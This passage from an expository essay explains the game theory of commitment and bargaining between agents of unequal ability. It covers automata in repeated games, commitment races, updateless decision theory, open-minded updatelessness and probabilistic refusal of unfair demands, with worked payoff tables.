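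Gilboa and Samet prove that if the automaton must be *connected*, the strong player has a dominant strategy. Roughly, the strong player experiments until it learns how the automaton responds, then settles into the sequence of moves that earns it the most. The experiments don't hurt it in the long run, because a finite number of bad rounds doesn't affect the average of an endless game.

The weak player can exploit this dominant strategy. It knows that the strong player will end up making the best response to any automaton, so it can choose an automaton whose best response suits the weak player. In Chicken, a single-state automaton that always stands firm is enough. The strong player learns that nothing it does will change the automaton's behaviour, and yields from then on.

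The weak player can also demand more than its share in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs from the extortion example (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, or 5 for a lone defector and 0 for the player it defects against), the weak player could use the following automaton, which starts in state 1.

| State | Automaton's move | Next state if the strong player cooperates | Next state if the strong player defects |
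|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperate | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | Defect | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | Defect | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | Defect | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | Defect | 1 | 5 |

If the strong player always cooperates, the automaton alternates between cooperating and defecting. The strong player then earns 3 and 0 in turn, averaging 1.5, while the weak player earns 3 and 5, averaging 4. The strong player could earn 5 by defecting in state 1, but it would then have to cooperate for three rounds, earning 0 in each, to return to that state. Repeating this cycle would average 1.25, and defecting in every round would average 1 in the long run. The strong player's best response is therefore to cooperate forever, even though the automaton defects every second round. With more states, the weak player could lower the strong player's average towards 1 and raise its own towards 4⅓.

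Gilboa and Samet call this "blackmail". It resembles the extortion strategies that Press and Dyson later found, which also work because the victim keeps adjusting towards whatever earns it more. But the victim here may be far more capable and may understand exactly what is happening.

### Why the automaton must be connected

An automaton is connected if some sequence of the opponent's moves leads from any of its states to any other. Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, explain that this condition rules out "vengeful" strategies, which can punish a player forever for something it did early in the game. For example, an automaton that cooperates until its opponent defects, and then defects forever, is not connected, because none of the opponent's moves can make it cooperate again.

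Without this condition, the strong player has no dominant strategy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, one automaton might cooperate forever if the strong player cooperates in the first round and defect forever if it doesn't, while another does the reverse. The strong player has to make its first move before it can tell which automaton it faces, and either move will make one of them defect forever. Against that automaton, it then averages at most 1, when the other first move would have let it average 5. Against connected automata, the strong player can experiment safely because it can undo every mistake.

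Fortnow and Whang extend the result to all finite automata by requiring less of the strong player. Its strategy must eventually do as well as any other strategy that began with the same moves. The strong player may make an irreversible mistake while it is learning, but it eventually does as well as that mistake allows.

The strong player can take extremely long to learn what an automaton rewards. Fortnow and Whang describe an automaton with n states that defects until the strong player plays one specific sequence of n − 1 moves. Whatever strategy the strong player uses, some sequence takes at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ rounds to find, which is more than a billion rounds for an automaton with 31 states. A strong player with limited patience might never find it, so a blackmailer in any real conflict would do better to make its demand obvious, as the five-state automaton does.

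The strong player's dominant strategy also depends on the weak player being limited to finite automata. Fortnow and Whang show that in the Prisoner's Dilemma, there is a polynomial-time program that has a best reply, but no computable strategy comes close to that reply, even after a grace period. The guarantee that a strong player will find its best response therefore doesn't extend to rivals that can run ordinary programs.

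The outcome reverses in zero-sum games. Gilboa and Samet prove that in a repeated zero-sum game, the strong player can hold the weak one down to its security level in the long run, even if the weak player can choose any finite automaton, connected or not. Because an automaton cannot randomise, its security level is the most it can guarantee with a single fixed action. In matching pennies that payoff is −1, and the strong player eventually predicts every move and wins nearly every round.

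Fortnow and Whang's comparison of the two games helps explain the difference. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the most the strong player can earn in a round depends on whether the automaton cooperates, so the automaton's moves can reward or punish it. In matching pennies, a player who predicts correctly earns 1 whether the other side shows heads or tails. The automaton therefore can't use its moves to reward or punish the strong player, and a vengeful state is useless. The strong player also learns much faster, because every round it loses gives it new information. An efficient strategy can beat any finite automaton after a number of rounds polynomial in the automaton's size.

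### What the cases have in common

The stronger player in each case is in the position of someone who moves second. Its choice depends on what the weaker player does, because it foresees or learns this and makes its best response. The weaker player knows this, and its own choice does not depend on the stronger player's response, either because it can't foresee the response in detail or because it has handed its choice over to an automaton. If r(m) is the stronger player's best response to a move m, the weaker player simply chooses the m that maximises its own payoff

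u(m, r(m))

An opponent can get this same commitment value from a no-regret learner. A commenter on the LessWrong post points out that the same thing happens without prediction if one player writes down a number, shows it to the other and leaves the room.

A player of ordinary ability loses in the same way if it sees the other's irreversible move before making its own, so intelligence itself doesn't cause the loss. A powerful predictor is more exposed because it will see the move unless it can choose not to look, and because its rivals can count on it to respond sensibly.

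The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a player often gains by visibly removing some of its own options. If a player can still yield, the other side has a reason to press for it. The driver who throws the steering wheel out of the car destroys this option. Slepnev's human achieves the same effect without destroying anything, because the agent can see that the human will not write a lower number. A commenter on the same post recalls that many of Schelling's examples benefit both sides. A borrower who pledges a house as security gives up the option of walking away from the debt and gets a loan the lender would otherwise have refused.

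A lack of ability can also remove an option. Seeman (2013), in *I'd Rather Stay Stupid*, imagines two players who must each decide whether to factor a large number. A player who factors it gets 1. A player who doesn't gets 3 if the other does, but both lose 10 if neither does. If only the second player has a quantum computer that can factor the number, the first player can't factor it, so the second has to, and the first gets 3. If the first player is given a quantum computer too, there are two new equilibria, and the first player averages only 1 in each. The old equilibrium also remains, so the new computer might do no harm, but the first player would still be wise to refuse it.

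In Seeman's next example, the harm is certain.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 1 | −2, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 3, 1 | −1, −1 |

The row player always does better with Bottom, so the column player chooses Left and the row player gets 3. If the row player receives a subsidy of 2 for choosing Top, its payoffs there rise to 4 and 0, and Top becomes its dominant action. The column player knows this and switches to Right, so the row player gets 0 instead of 3, even though the subsidy lowered none of its payoffs.

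Seeman proves that this cannot happen if the original game is a two-player *constant-sum* game, where the payoffs always add up to the same total. (In zero-sum games, that total is 0.) Before the improvement, the player had a strategy that guaranteed at least the value of the game. If none of the player's payoffs fall, that strategy still guarantees at least as much, so the player can do no worse in equilibrium. The proof holds even if the other player's payoffs also change. Greater ability therefore doesn't hurt a player in these games, even if the opponent knows about it.

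### Does the weaker side really win?

One reply is that a rock resting on a car's accelerator also "wins" at Chicken, but gains nothing because it has no preferences. But the human who writes 9 wants the money, as does the player who chooses the automaton, and someone who puts a rock on the accelerator may also gain from the result. The driver coming the other way has to yield whether or not anybody gains.

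The problem is more serious when both drivers stand firm. If each reasons that the other will foresee this and yield, they crash. Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, attributes this mistake to confusing two statements. A driver who believes that both drivers are rational, and that each knows what rationality requires, can accept "if I am going to stand firm, the other driver expects it". It doesn't follow that "if I were to stand firm, the other driver would expect it", and only the second statement gives the driver a reason to stand firm.

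Gibbard illustrates the difference with someone who has won prizes of $58 and $67 and must give the correct total to collect them. Because this person is good at arithmetic, they can rightly think, before doing the sum, "if I am going to answer $130, the total is $130". But that is no reason to answer $130, because doing so would not change the total.

Slepnev's human can rely on the second statement because the agent simulates the human's actual reasoning. If the human were to write 8, the simulation would write 8 too. The human couldn't rely on it against an opponent who is very intelligent but simply expects the human to do whatever is reasonable. If that opponent expected the human to write 5, it would write 5 as well, and if the human wrote 9 instead, both would get nothing. The weaker side therefore gains only from a rival that tracks its actual choice, which is a much stronger condition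 than being intelligent.

The predictor might also follow a policy of refusing such demands, as Soares and Fallenstein recommend for blackmail. In their example, a researcher can release a computer virus that will cost both the researcher and an AI agent at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. An agent that decides after the virus is out will pay, but one that has chosen the best policy for the whole situation refuses, so the researcher never releases the virus. This works because the researcher's choice depends on a forecast of the agent's response. The human who writes 9, however, relies only on the agent's reputation for prediction, so if the agent has a policy of refusing that the human hasn't heard about, both lose their payoff.

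Finally, the weaker side has to know that its rival can predict it. The human correctly foresees that the agent will write 1 by knowing one general fact about the agent, without simulating it, though some commenters on the LessWrong post conclude that the human is a perfect predictor as well. This kind of knowledge can be enough. *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, mentions Slepnev's formal model of a version of Newcomb's problem. In the model, the agent has more computing power, while the predictor reasons from stronger axioms and can prove that the agent's proof system is sound, so in a sense each knows what the other will do.

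Extra computing power can hurt the agent in this problem. In the usual version, a transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds $1 million only if the predictor expects the agent to leave the transparent one. An agent that can simulate the predictor learns whether the opaque box is full, and may then conclude that taking both boxes is better either way. The predictor can work out that the agent will reason like this, so it leaves the opaque box empty.

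A better predictor would avoid this disadvantage if it kept its ability secret. According to Seeman, Abraham Neyman showed that new information cannot reduce a player's equilibrium payoff if the other players don't know the player has it. Seeman adds that people sometimes act less able than they are so that others expect less of them. If the predictor hid its ability, the human in Slepnev's example would have no reason to write 9, but a superintelligence with a public record of accurate predictions might struggle to hide it.

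## Committing before the other side does

A powerful predictor loses at Chicken because it sees its rival's choice before making its own. One remedy is to commit irrevocably to driving straight before predicting what its rival will do. But the rival can do the same, and if both commit, they will crash.

### The commitment races problem

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) describes how this could happen to agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and give no weight to how their options came about. Kokotajlo calls such agents "bullies" because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and "cowards" because they will themselves give in to a credible threat. Whoever commits first can therefore largely control what the others do. Concern for reputation discourages giving in when little is at stake, since a child who gives lunch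 money to one bully may attract more, but it may not be enough when the stakes are very high.

An agent commits "first" here if it commits before it has learned, by observation or by reasoning, what the others have committed to. The order in time doesn't matter, so two agents can both commit first and discover only years later that their commitments clash.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think about game theory for a while and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts as bullying any demand above the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other counts any demand above the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

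Suppose two agents have to divide 10 units, and one of them can use at most 5. The Nash solution gives them 5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives 3⅓ to that agent and 6⅔ to the other, so each gets two thirds of the most it could use. If each insists on the solution that favours it, their demands add up to 11⅔, and both have committed to fighting over the 1⅔ units that don't exist.

Kokotajlo argues that even capable agents may fail to foresee this and choose better commitments, because they have to weigh the value of further thought against the risk that someone else commits in the meantime. Like players in the centipede game, they would all do better if everyone kept thinking, but each has a reason to stop early and commit.

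Another objection is that people rarely make devastating threats or fight destructive battles, so AI systems may not either. But an AI might be able to bind itself simply by changing its own code. It might also be able to prove it had done so more easily than a person could, and be harder to retaliate against. Kokotajlo gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but fortunately had no way to bind herself to do it. Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races are a big problem, and has since said that agents worthy of being called rational will probably handle them better than people do.

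### When an early commitment pays

With the payoffs used so far for Chicken, a driver gets 1 if it stands firm and the other yields, −1 if it yields to a driver who stands firm, 0 if both yield, and −10 in a crash. Suppose a driver thinks that its rival will yield with probability y if the driver commits now. Committing then earns it an average of

y − 10(1 − y) = 11y − 10

If the driver waits and its rival commits first, the driver has to yield and gets −1. Committing is then better if 11y − 10 is greater than −1, so y must be above 9/11, or about 82 per cent. If waiting would instead lead both drivers to yield, y must be above 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

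Now suppose each driver expects that if it waits, the other will commit, and puts y at 90 per cent. Each expects to average −0.1 by committing and −1 by waiting, so both commit and get −10. Both calculated correctly but were wrong about the other driver, and neither could have checked without giving up the chance to commit first.

*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* describes this as the difference between what is best *ex ante*, given what an agent knew when it chose, and what is best *ex post*, given what happened. A crash is worse for both drivers than some agreement they could have made, but it can still result from choices that looked best to each at the time.

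The threshold also depends on how much a driver minds crashing. If its payoff from a crash is −2, committing is better than waiting and yielding whenever y is above a third, but if the payoff is −100, y must be above 98 per cent. DiGiovanni doesn't expect very aggressive demands to be the norm, because they are riskier than fair ones, but an AI with unusual values might find the risk acceptable.

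### Updatelessness and the counterfactual mugging

An agent can get some of the benefits of a commitment without making one, if it always acts as it would earlier have wanted to commit itself to act. The usual example is the *counterfactual mugging*, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009, according to *Timeline of decision theory*. In the version given in LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, Omega, an imaginary predictor that is always honest and right, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 after tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega asks for the money.

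An agent that considers only its present situation will refuse, because it would be paying $100 for nothing. But before the toss, a policy of paying was worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

on average, while a policy of refusing was worth nothing. The agent can't solve the problem by signing a contract in advance, because in Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* it first hears of the game after the coin has landed.

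LessWrong's *updateless decision theory* explains that agents using either of the two most common decision theories, causal and evidential, would agree to pay if asked beforehand but refuse when the time came. Evidential decision theory, the main rival to causal decision theory, judges an act by what it would be evidence for. Wei Dai proposed an alternative, later known as updateless decision theory, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). An updateless agent chooses the policy that looks best according to its *prior*, the beliefs it started with. A policy specifies an action for each possible observation. The agent follows its policy even after learning that the coin landed the wrong way, so it pays Omega.

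A mathematical fact, such as whether the trillionth digit of pi is even, could replace the coin. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit has the same reason to adopt a policy of paying. Calculating it is like seeing how the coin landed. This matters in bargaining because an agent can learn about its rivals by reasoning as well as by watching them.

Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), apply the idea to Chicken. A predictor foresees Alice's policy and moves first, choosing its best response. Alice sees this move before making her own. If her policy is to yield when the predictor stands firm, it stands firm and she gets −1. If her policy is to stand firm whatever happens, the predictor yields and she gets 1. Carrying out this second policy against a predictor that had already stood firm would give her −10, a loss like the $100 paid to Omega. But an ordinary predictor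 would foresee the policy and never stand firm against her.

Alice might also meet a predictor that stands firm whatever her policy is, which Macé and colleagues call "crazy". She should adopt a policy of always standing firm only if she thinks the chance of meeting one is below 2/11. This is the same threshold as before, because at 2/11 the other 9/11 of predictors would yield. An updateless agent still has to gamble, because it must judge from its prior how its rivals will respond.

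### The trade-off between learning and commitment

Martín Soto, who worked on formal theories of updatelessness with Abram Demski, argued in 2024 that no decision theory can avoid this gamble in general. The argument has four premises:

- If an agent lets its action depend on what its rival does, it can always make its best response and avoid a crash. But the rival can then choose the move that produces the response it wants.
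- If the agent's action doesn't depend on what its rival does, the rival can't steer it. But the agent will crash if the rival has also committed to standing firm.
- The same choice arises before either side has moved, because thinking about a rival's incentives, or roughly simulating it, also reveals something about what it will do.
- An agent could try to learn everything first and then decide which information to use. But if this decision depends on the information, the rival can influence it, and if it doesn't, the agent is back to acting without the information.

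Soto concludes that agents have to weigh the benefits of learning each piece of information against the benefits of committing without it. An agent that has thought for three seconds might reason that, if it kept thinking, it could discover that a rival is stubborn and then want to yield. It might therefore commit to standing firm immediately, while it still expects its rivals to give way. Demski calls the contest between two updateless agents "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

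The fourth premise is the most important, because without it an agent could postpone the problem. It seems logically correct, but it shows only that no rule works for every possible prior and rival. Soto accepts that agents may find most information safe to use in practice, or that partial solutions work well among the rivals that actually exist.

One commenter suggested a compromise in which an agent uses everything it can calculate but remains updateless about what it observes. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking. It would pay Omega when the coin was real and refuse when it was a digit of pi. Soto mainly doubts whether all the other agents would adopt the same rule. A rival that didn't adopt it could commit before thinking and rely on the agent to work out that it had committed and give way.

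### Does an updateless agent need to fear information?

Yudkowsky objected that this misdescribes updatelessness. In his view, an updateless agent reacts to what it learns as its past self would have wanted, so it doesn't need to stay ignorant. If it would do better by ignoring a fact, it can learn the fact and ignore it. The only exception would be if a perverse rival punished the agent for having the information, and Yudkowsky argues that such a rival should lose by doing so.

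Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn whatever it likes, and said that describing it as "scared" of information was a caricature. But the agent must decide in advance whether to let its actions depend on what it learns. It makes this decision using its prior, and two updateless agents with different priors may adopt policies that conflict.

DiGiovanni's *Taboo “equilibrium”* (2026) describes one way a rival could profit by treating informed agents worse. Two AI agents, Alice and Bob, will bargain through programs that each can verify. Before choosing his program, Bob could look up Alice's on a trusted server and make sure that his demands fit hers. But Alice can write her program so that it demands more if Bob looked first. She would do this because she expects to gain from it, not to punish him. Someone who looks first probably intends to adapt, so Bob's looking is evidence that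 he will concede. If Bob foresees this, he may prefer to commit without looking.

Yudkowsky could reply that Bob should look and then refuse to concede more than he would have without looking. If Alice expected that, her clause would gain her nothing. But then looking would not protect Bob from a clash, which was his reason for doing it. So Yudkowsky is right that information itself is harmless to an updateless agent, but the agent still faces a trade-off between adapting and standing firm.

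Yudkowsky also argues that commitment races happen only among agents that respond foolishly to apparent commitments, and that a sensible agent would refuse unfair demands just often enough to make them unprofitable. When Dai objected that nobody had turned this into a general decision theory, Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural problem with no known solution. He meant the proposal to describe what a solution should look like.

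### Does greater intelligence help?

Soto argues that superintelligent agents won't necessarily find a way around the problem, though they will presumably do many things that look impossible to people. Improving at Go makes it easier to beat a human, whose skill is fixed, but not a copy of yourself, because the copy improves too, at least until both of you play perfectly. Soto thinks that avoiding commitment races is more like playing the copy. Smarter agents will find more reliable ways to coordinate, but they will also find cleverer ways to cheat those arrangements and take a little more for themselves. The first ability may grow faster than the second, but that needs its own argument.

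The comparison with Go is imperfect because one copy's win is the other's loss, whereas both drivers in Chicken want to avoid a crash and would benefit from a reliable way to do so. Soto's argument is therefore a good reason not to assume that coordination will succeed, but weak evidence that it will fail. Soto estimates that most superintelligences are less likely than not to coordinate easily without falling into commitment races.

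DiGiovanni gives more specific reasons why capable agents might still make incompatible demands. Besides looking at Alice's program first, Bob could write a program that lowers its demands whenever they are incompatible with hers. But this gives Alice a reason to demand more from such programs, so Bob may choose one that doesn't lower its demands.

The two agents could also avoid a clash if they reasoned so similarly that each could treat its own choice as settling the other's. DiGiovanni replies that sharing a decision theory isn't enough for this. Two agents with the same theory may still describe the problem differently, notice different evidence or use different shortcuts in their calculations.

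Capable agents may not all converge on the same way of bargaining, because how well a method works depends on whom the agent bargains with. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that AI systems that have dealt with different populations could learn different methods, even if each learned well from its experience. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that agents able to read each other's code might find aggressive commitments more attractive, because they could make those commitments more credible.

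Learning about a particular rival may not help enough either. In Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, players learn to predict each other by playing the same game many times. But Alice may face Bob only once over something of great value, and her evidence may come from smaller disputes that Bob handled when he had different beliefs about his rivals. DiGiovanni sees no obvious way for her to extrapolate from those disputes, so he doubts that AI agents would bargain as Nash equilibrium predicts.

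These arguments show that clashes are possible, but DiGiovanni says they don't show that clashes are inevitable or rational. In the same work, DiGiovanni criticises loose talk of "moving first". Bob has a reason to ignore Alice's demands if she would exploit his attention to them, but it doesn't follow that he should ignore everything about her, including an offer that would make both of them better off.

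In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), DiGiovanni also drops the assumption that each agent commits only once. An agent can first commit to something limited, such as never accepting less than half, and settle the rest after more thought. It can also close the channels through which it would learn of its rival's commitments. Suppose Alice cannot yet credibly commit to the sophisticated program she wants to use. By closing her channels, she can show Bob that a high demand made now won't influence her, which removes his reason to make one. But Bob might close his channels too, and each could then commit to something the other would never have accepted. The model leaves out private information and bargaining among more than two agents, so it may understate how hard agreement would be.

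### An argument that superintelligence can easily solve the problem

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a LessWrong post from April 2025, argues instead that there is no hurry. An agent has to commit before it simulates its rivals and reads their commitments, and before its own reasoning becomes too complex for them to simulate. Neither deadline forces it to commit within seconds, so it can think about bargaining for as long as it likes, choose a reasonable commitment, and only then look at anyone else's.

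On this view, the stubborn rocks in the thought experiments have little power in practice. A real rock is not intelligent enough to matter, and an intelligent agent that makes itself like a rock has to choose its ultimatum before it knows what others have chosen. The others will also have committed by the time they see it, so an extreme ultimatum is likely to end in a clash.

Reasonable commitments might still overlap slightly, so the post proposes penalties that grow with the overlap. Two agents divide a pie, and each commits to taking 51 per cent without knowing what the other will do. Each also commits to destroying whatever the other takes above 49 per cent, and then another half a per cent of the pie for every per cent by which its own share falls short of 51. These penalties feed on each other, but they settle down. If each side ends up with x, then

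x = 49 − ½(51 − x)

so x is 47, and the small overlap costs the two sides only 6 per cent of the pie between them. The same rule gives the other results in the table.

| First side's demand | Second side's demand | First side keeps | Second side keeps | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 51% | 51% | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| 51% | 70% | 9% | 28% | 63% |

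The second part of the penalty discourages bluffing. Without it, an agent that demanded 70 per cent would get all of it from a rival that asked for only 30, and would still keep 49 per cent against a rival that asked for 51, so it would lose nothing by trying. The second part cuts that 49 per cent to 28. But the penalty also causes large losses when the demands overlap a lot, so the method works well only if the two sides already have similar ideas of a reasonable share. The post assumes that superintelligent agents would, which DiGiovanni disputes.

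An update to the post on 13 April, days after it appeared, put the chance that the solution works at only 75 per cent, because an agent thinking about what to commit to might accidentally imagine its rival accurately. This is close to Soto's third premise. If general reasoning about bargaining already reveals what rivals are likely to do, an agent can't think for as long as it likes and still be sure of committing first.

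An update of 16 April described a "potentially fatal flaw". An agent could add an exception to its commitment and yield to any rival that turned itself into a rock before the rival could foresee the exception. Every agent has a reason to do this, because it would prevent some crashes and wouldn't encourage rivals to become rocks in the hope of benefiting, as the exception doesn't cover those that do. But an agent that turned itself into a rock without foreseeing the exception would then win, so committing before thinking would again be an advantage.

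A commenter suggested another solution, in which an agent refuses a rock's demand to discourage whoever decided to create the rock, even though the rock itself can't respond. If agents generally did this, turning oneself into a rock would no longer be worthwhile. This works only if the potential rock-maker anticipates the refusal. The post's author at first thought simpler minds couldn't do so, but came to consider it possible. After these changes, the post defends only the weaker claim that graded penalties can stop a small overlap between commitments from turning into a disaster. That claim holds up, but it doesn't show that the problem is easy.

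### Revising a commitment made in ignorance

An agent that commits early may not have thought of the possibility that matters most. Alice might adopt a policy of always standing firm without realising that some predictors are "crazy", a label that can also cover rational agents committed to a principle of fairness she has never considered. In Chicken, a *closed-minded* updateless agent keeps to its original policy even after discovering such a possibility, and crashes.

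Macé and colleagues propose *open-minded updatelessness* as an alternative. When the agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it asks what its prior should have been if it had known of this possibility from the start. It then follows whichever policy looks best from that corrected starting point. This differs from ordinary learning, because the agent doesn't count what has happened since as evidence. Suppose Alice sees the predictor stand firm, and this makes her realise that crazy predictors exist. If she decides she should have given them a probability above 2/11 all along, she yields. Otherwise she stands firm. (Macé and colleagues' own threshold is 1/10, because Alice gets 0 in their version, not 1, when the predictor yields.)

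This is clearly better than ignoring the discovery, but an ordinary predictor can exploit it by standing firm, because it can foresee that Alice will then think of crazy predictors and yield, which gets her −1. She could prevent this by refusing to change her policy whenever a change would let a rival exploit her, but then she would crash into predictors that really are crazy. Macé and colleagues show that, in general, no agent can both do what looks best from its corrected prior and be safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer the first, since the second "unduly privileges avoiding exploitation".

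The counterfactual mugging also shows how a fixed prior can harm an agent. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) describes a version in which Omega returns the next week with the same request, based on the same coin toss. Under the agent's original prior, both outcomes are still equally likely, so the argument for paying is as good as it was the first time. If Omega came back every week for a year, an agent that kept to that prior would pay $5,200 over a toss whose result it had known since the first visit.

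Open-mindedness helps most when agents clash because of an avoidable mistake. For example, if neither had thought of some impartial way to divide the gains, both can adopt it once they discover it. Open-mindedness doesn't help if each agent knows all the options and still avoids responding to the other's demands. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* explains that two updateless agents are then playing ordinary Chicken with simultaneous moves, and each will stand firm if it is confident enough that the other will yield.

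An open-minded agent may also have a reason to become closed-minded. Macé and colleagues note that others may find a fixed policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. Agents could therefore end up racing again, this time to stop reconsidering. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, worries in its 2026 research agenda that AI systems or the people directing them will lock in commitments that rule out even changes that would benefit every side.

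### A delay before commitments bind

Another proposal would have agents register their commitments with a shared authority, such as an international body or a computer network that nobody controls alone. A commitment would become binding only after a fixed period, and its maker could withdraw it before then. Each side would submit its final decision in a sealed form that others could check later but not read in advance. Only the side that registered second could make its decision depend on the other's.

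In the proposal's example, a driver gets 10 for winning at Chicken, −20 for yielding and −100 in a crash. Alice commits to standing firm after one second. Bob does the same a second later, before seeing her commitment. Under ordinary rules they would crash, but here they have a minute to reconsider. Bob submits a decision to withdraw his commitment if Alice doesn't withdraw hers. Alice keeps her commitment, so she gets 10 and Bob gets −20.

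Alice and Bob can do better with a further rule. Bob offers to stop, admit defeat publicly and pay Alice a small sum if she stops too, which would give her a payoff of 11 and him −1. Alice accepts on condition that he keeps his promise. Neither would have had time to think of this during the race.

Despite the delay, Bob could keep his commitment and hope that Alice backs down. But both know who registered first, and only Bob can safely wait to see what she does, so the obvious way to avoid a crash is for him to back down instead.

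The harder problem is getting agents to use the system. An agent that expects to win a race under the old rules has a reason to commit outside it, so the authority would have to make those commitments less credible or harder to make. An agent could also announce its decision publicly and hire a trusted proxy to submit it, which would make the commitment credible before the delay ended.

The proposal also needs a clock that both sides accept. Companies or states that already share institutions might agree on one. But Kokotajlo's "first" refers to what each agent has learned or worked out, and two agents that reason about each other before they communicate have nowhere to register. For rivals that can use the proposal, the delay makes a hasty commitment much less dangerous, though whoever registers first still has an advantage.

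## Refusing unfair demands and reading each other's code

An agent that always gives way to stubborn rivals encourages them to demand more, but if it never gives way, it gets nothing from them. It can instead give way only some of the time, so that an unfair demand earns the rival slightly less on average than a fair one.

### Refusing some of the time

Suppose that in the demand game Alice learns Bob's demand before naming her own, and Bob knows how she will respond. If she thinks f is a fair share for him and he demands a larger share, d, she accepts with a probability just under f/d. Bob then averages just under f, so he would do slightly better by asking for f.

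If f is 5 and Bob demands 9, Alice names 1 a little less than five ninths of the time. Otherwise she names 5, and neither gets anything. Bob averages just under 5 and Alice about 0.56. The table gives the results for other demands, ignoring the small margin.

| Bob's demand | Alice accepts | Bob's average | Alice's average | Average waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Always | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 83% | 5 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
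| 7 | 71% | 5 | 2.14 | 2.86 |
| 8 | 63% | 5 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 9 | 56% | 5 | 0.56 | 4.44 |

Arbital's entry *ultimatum game* credits this rule to Yudkowsky. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. If Alice refused every offer below $5, she would get nothing from a proposer who honestly thought $4.99 was fair.

The 2024 LessWrong post *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* extends the rule to threats in general. One reader suggested a simpler version, in which Alice accepts with a probability equal to the share she is offered. Bob's best demand would still be 5, but Alice would refuse half of all even splits.

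People also sometimes refuse low offers. In one set of experimental results quoted in Arbital's entry, responders accepted $5 in 96 per cent of cases, $4 in 79 per cent, $3 in 45 per cent and $1 in 20 per cent. A proposer facing them would average $4.80 by offering $5, $4.74 by offering $4 and $1.80 by offering $1, so these people punished very low offers more than the rule requires.

Responders who scored well on a test of reflective thinking accepted offers of $4 about 92 per cent of the time. A proposer could average $5.52 by offering them $4, compared with $4.95 by offering an even split. By this measure, the more reflective players were slightly easier to exploit, though the figures come from a single source.

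### Opponents that don't respond

Refusing only hurts Alice if her opponent would make the same demand anyway. If Bob is the rock that always demands 9, Alice averages only 0.56 by following the rule, when she could get 1 by giving way every time.

The rule can still be worthwhile if she also meets other opponents. Suppose a fraction r of her opponents are rocks, while the rest know her policy and respond in their own interest. If she always gives way, everyone demands 9 and she averages 1. If she follows the rule, the opponents who aren't rocks ask for 5 and she averages 5(1 − r) + 0.56r, which is more than 1 when r is below 90 per cent.

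Alice would do even better if she gave way to real rocks and applied the rule only to opponents who could respond. A commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that a driver should swerve to avoid a boulder. But if Alice gives way to boulders, other agents have a reason to look like them. Another commenter compared this to companies that use customer service staff with no authority to change the terms. Defenders of the rule reply, as they do for rocks in commitment races, that Alice should sometimes refuse if someone put the boulder there to make her give way. But she may not be able to tell whether anyone did.

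Refusing unfair demands can lead to larger losses in Chicken. With the payoffs used earlier, suppose the fair outcome is for both drivers to yield and get 0. A rival who stands firm gets 1 if the driver yields and −10 if they crash, so the driver must yield slightly less than 10/11 of the time to make standing firm unprofitable. If the rival still stands firm, the driver averages about −1.82, which is below its security level of −1. The driver can therefore deter unfair demands only by risking exploitation in the strictest sense.

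A rival who can make a second offer can also get around the rule. Suppose Bob first demands 9, which Alice accepts about five ninths of the time, and offers an even split whenever she refuses. If she accepts the second offer, Bob averages about 7.2 and Alice 2.8. She could prevent this by rejecting even fair offers once she has refused a first one, but then she would lose deals with people who come back for honest reasons, such as finding that their alternative was worse than they thought.

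A more basic objection is that Bob can use the same reasoning and adopt a policy of demanding 9 because he expects Alice to adjust to it. A commenter on the LessWrong post argues that something else must break this symmetry, such as cooperation between potential victims of threats. The rule also doesn't stop a rival who committed before learning of it, as can happen in a commitment race.

### Two honest views of what is fair

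Refusals can occur even when neither side is greedy. Suppose Alice and Bob each sincerely believe that they deserve more than half, perhaps because each thinks they did more of the work. Bob demands the share he considers fair for himself, and Alice applies the rule using her own view of his fair share. If both think they deserve 6, Alice thinks Bob deserves 4, so she accepts his demand of 6 two thirds of the time.

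| Share each side thinks it deserves | Alice accepts | Bob's average | Alice's average | Average waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 82% | 4.5 | 3.68 | 1.82 |
| 6 | 67% | 4 | 2.67 | 3.33 |
| 7 | 43% | 3 | 1.29 | 5.71 |
| 8 | 25% | 2 | 0.5 | 7.5 |

Small disagreements therefore waste a fair amount, and large ones waste most of what the two sides could have shared. Bob also has little reason to lower his demand, because he averages almost as much by asking for 7 as by asking for the 3 that Alice would always accept. Alice can give him a stronger reason by refusing more often, but that increases the waste.

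The two sides could also adjust their views of fairness after repeated refusals. But if Alice raised her estimate of Bob's fair share whenever they failed to agree, Bob could gain by being stubborn. One commenter worries that without such adjustments, the rule could be almost as wasteful in complicated real disputes as never giving in.

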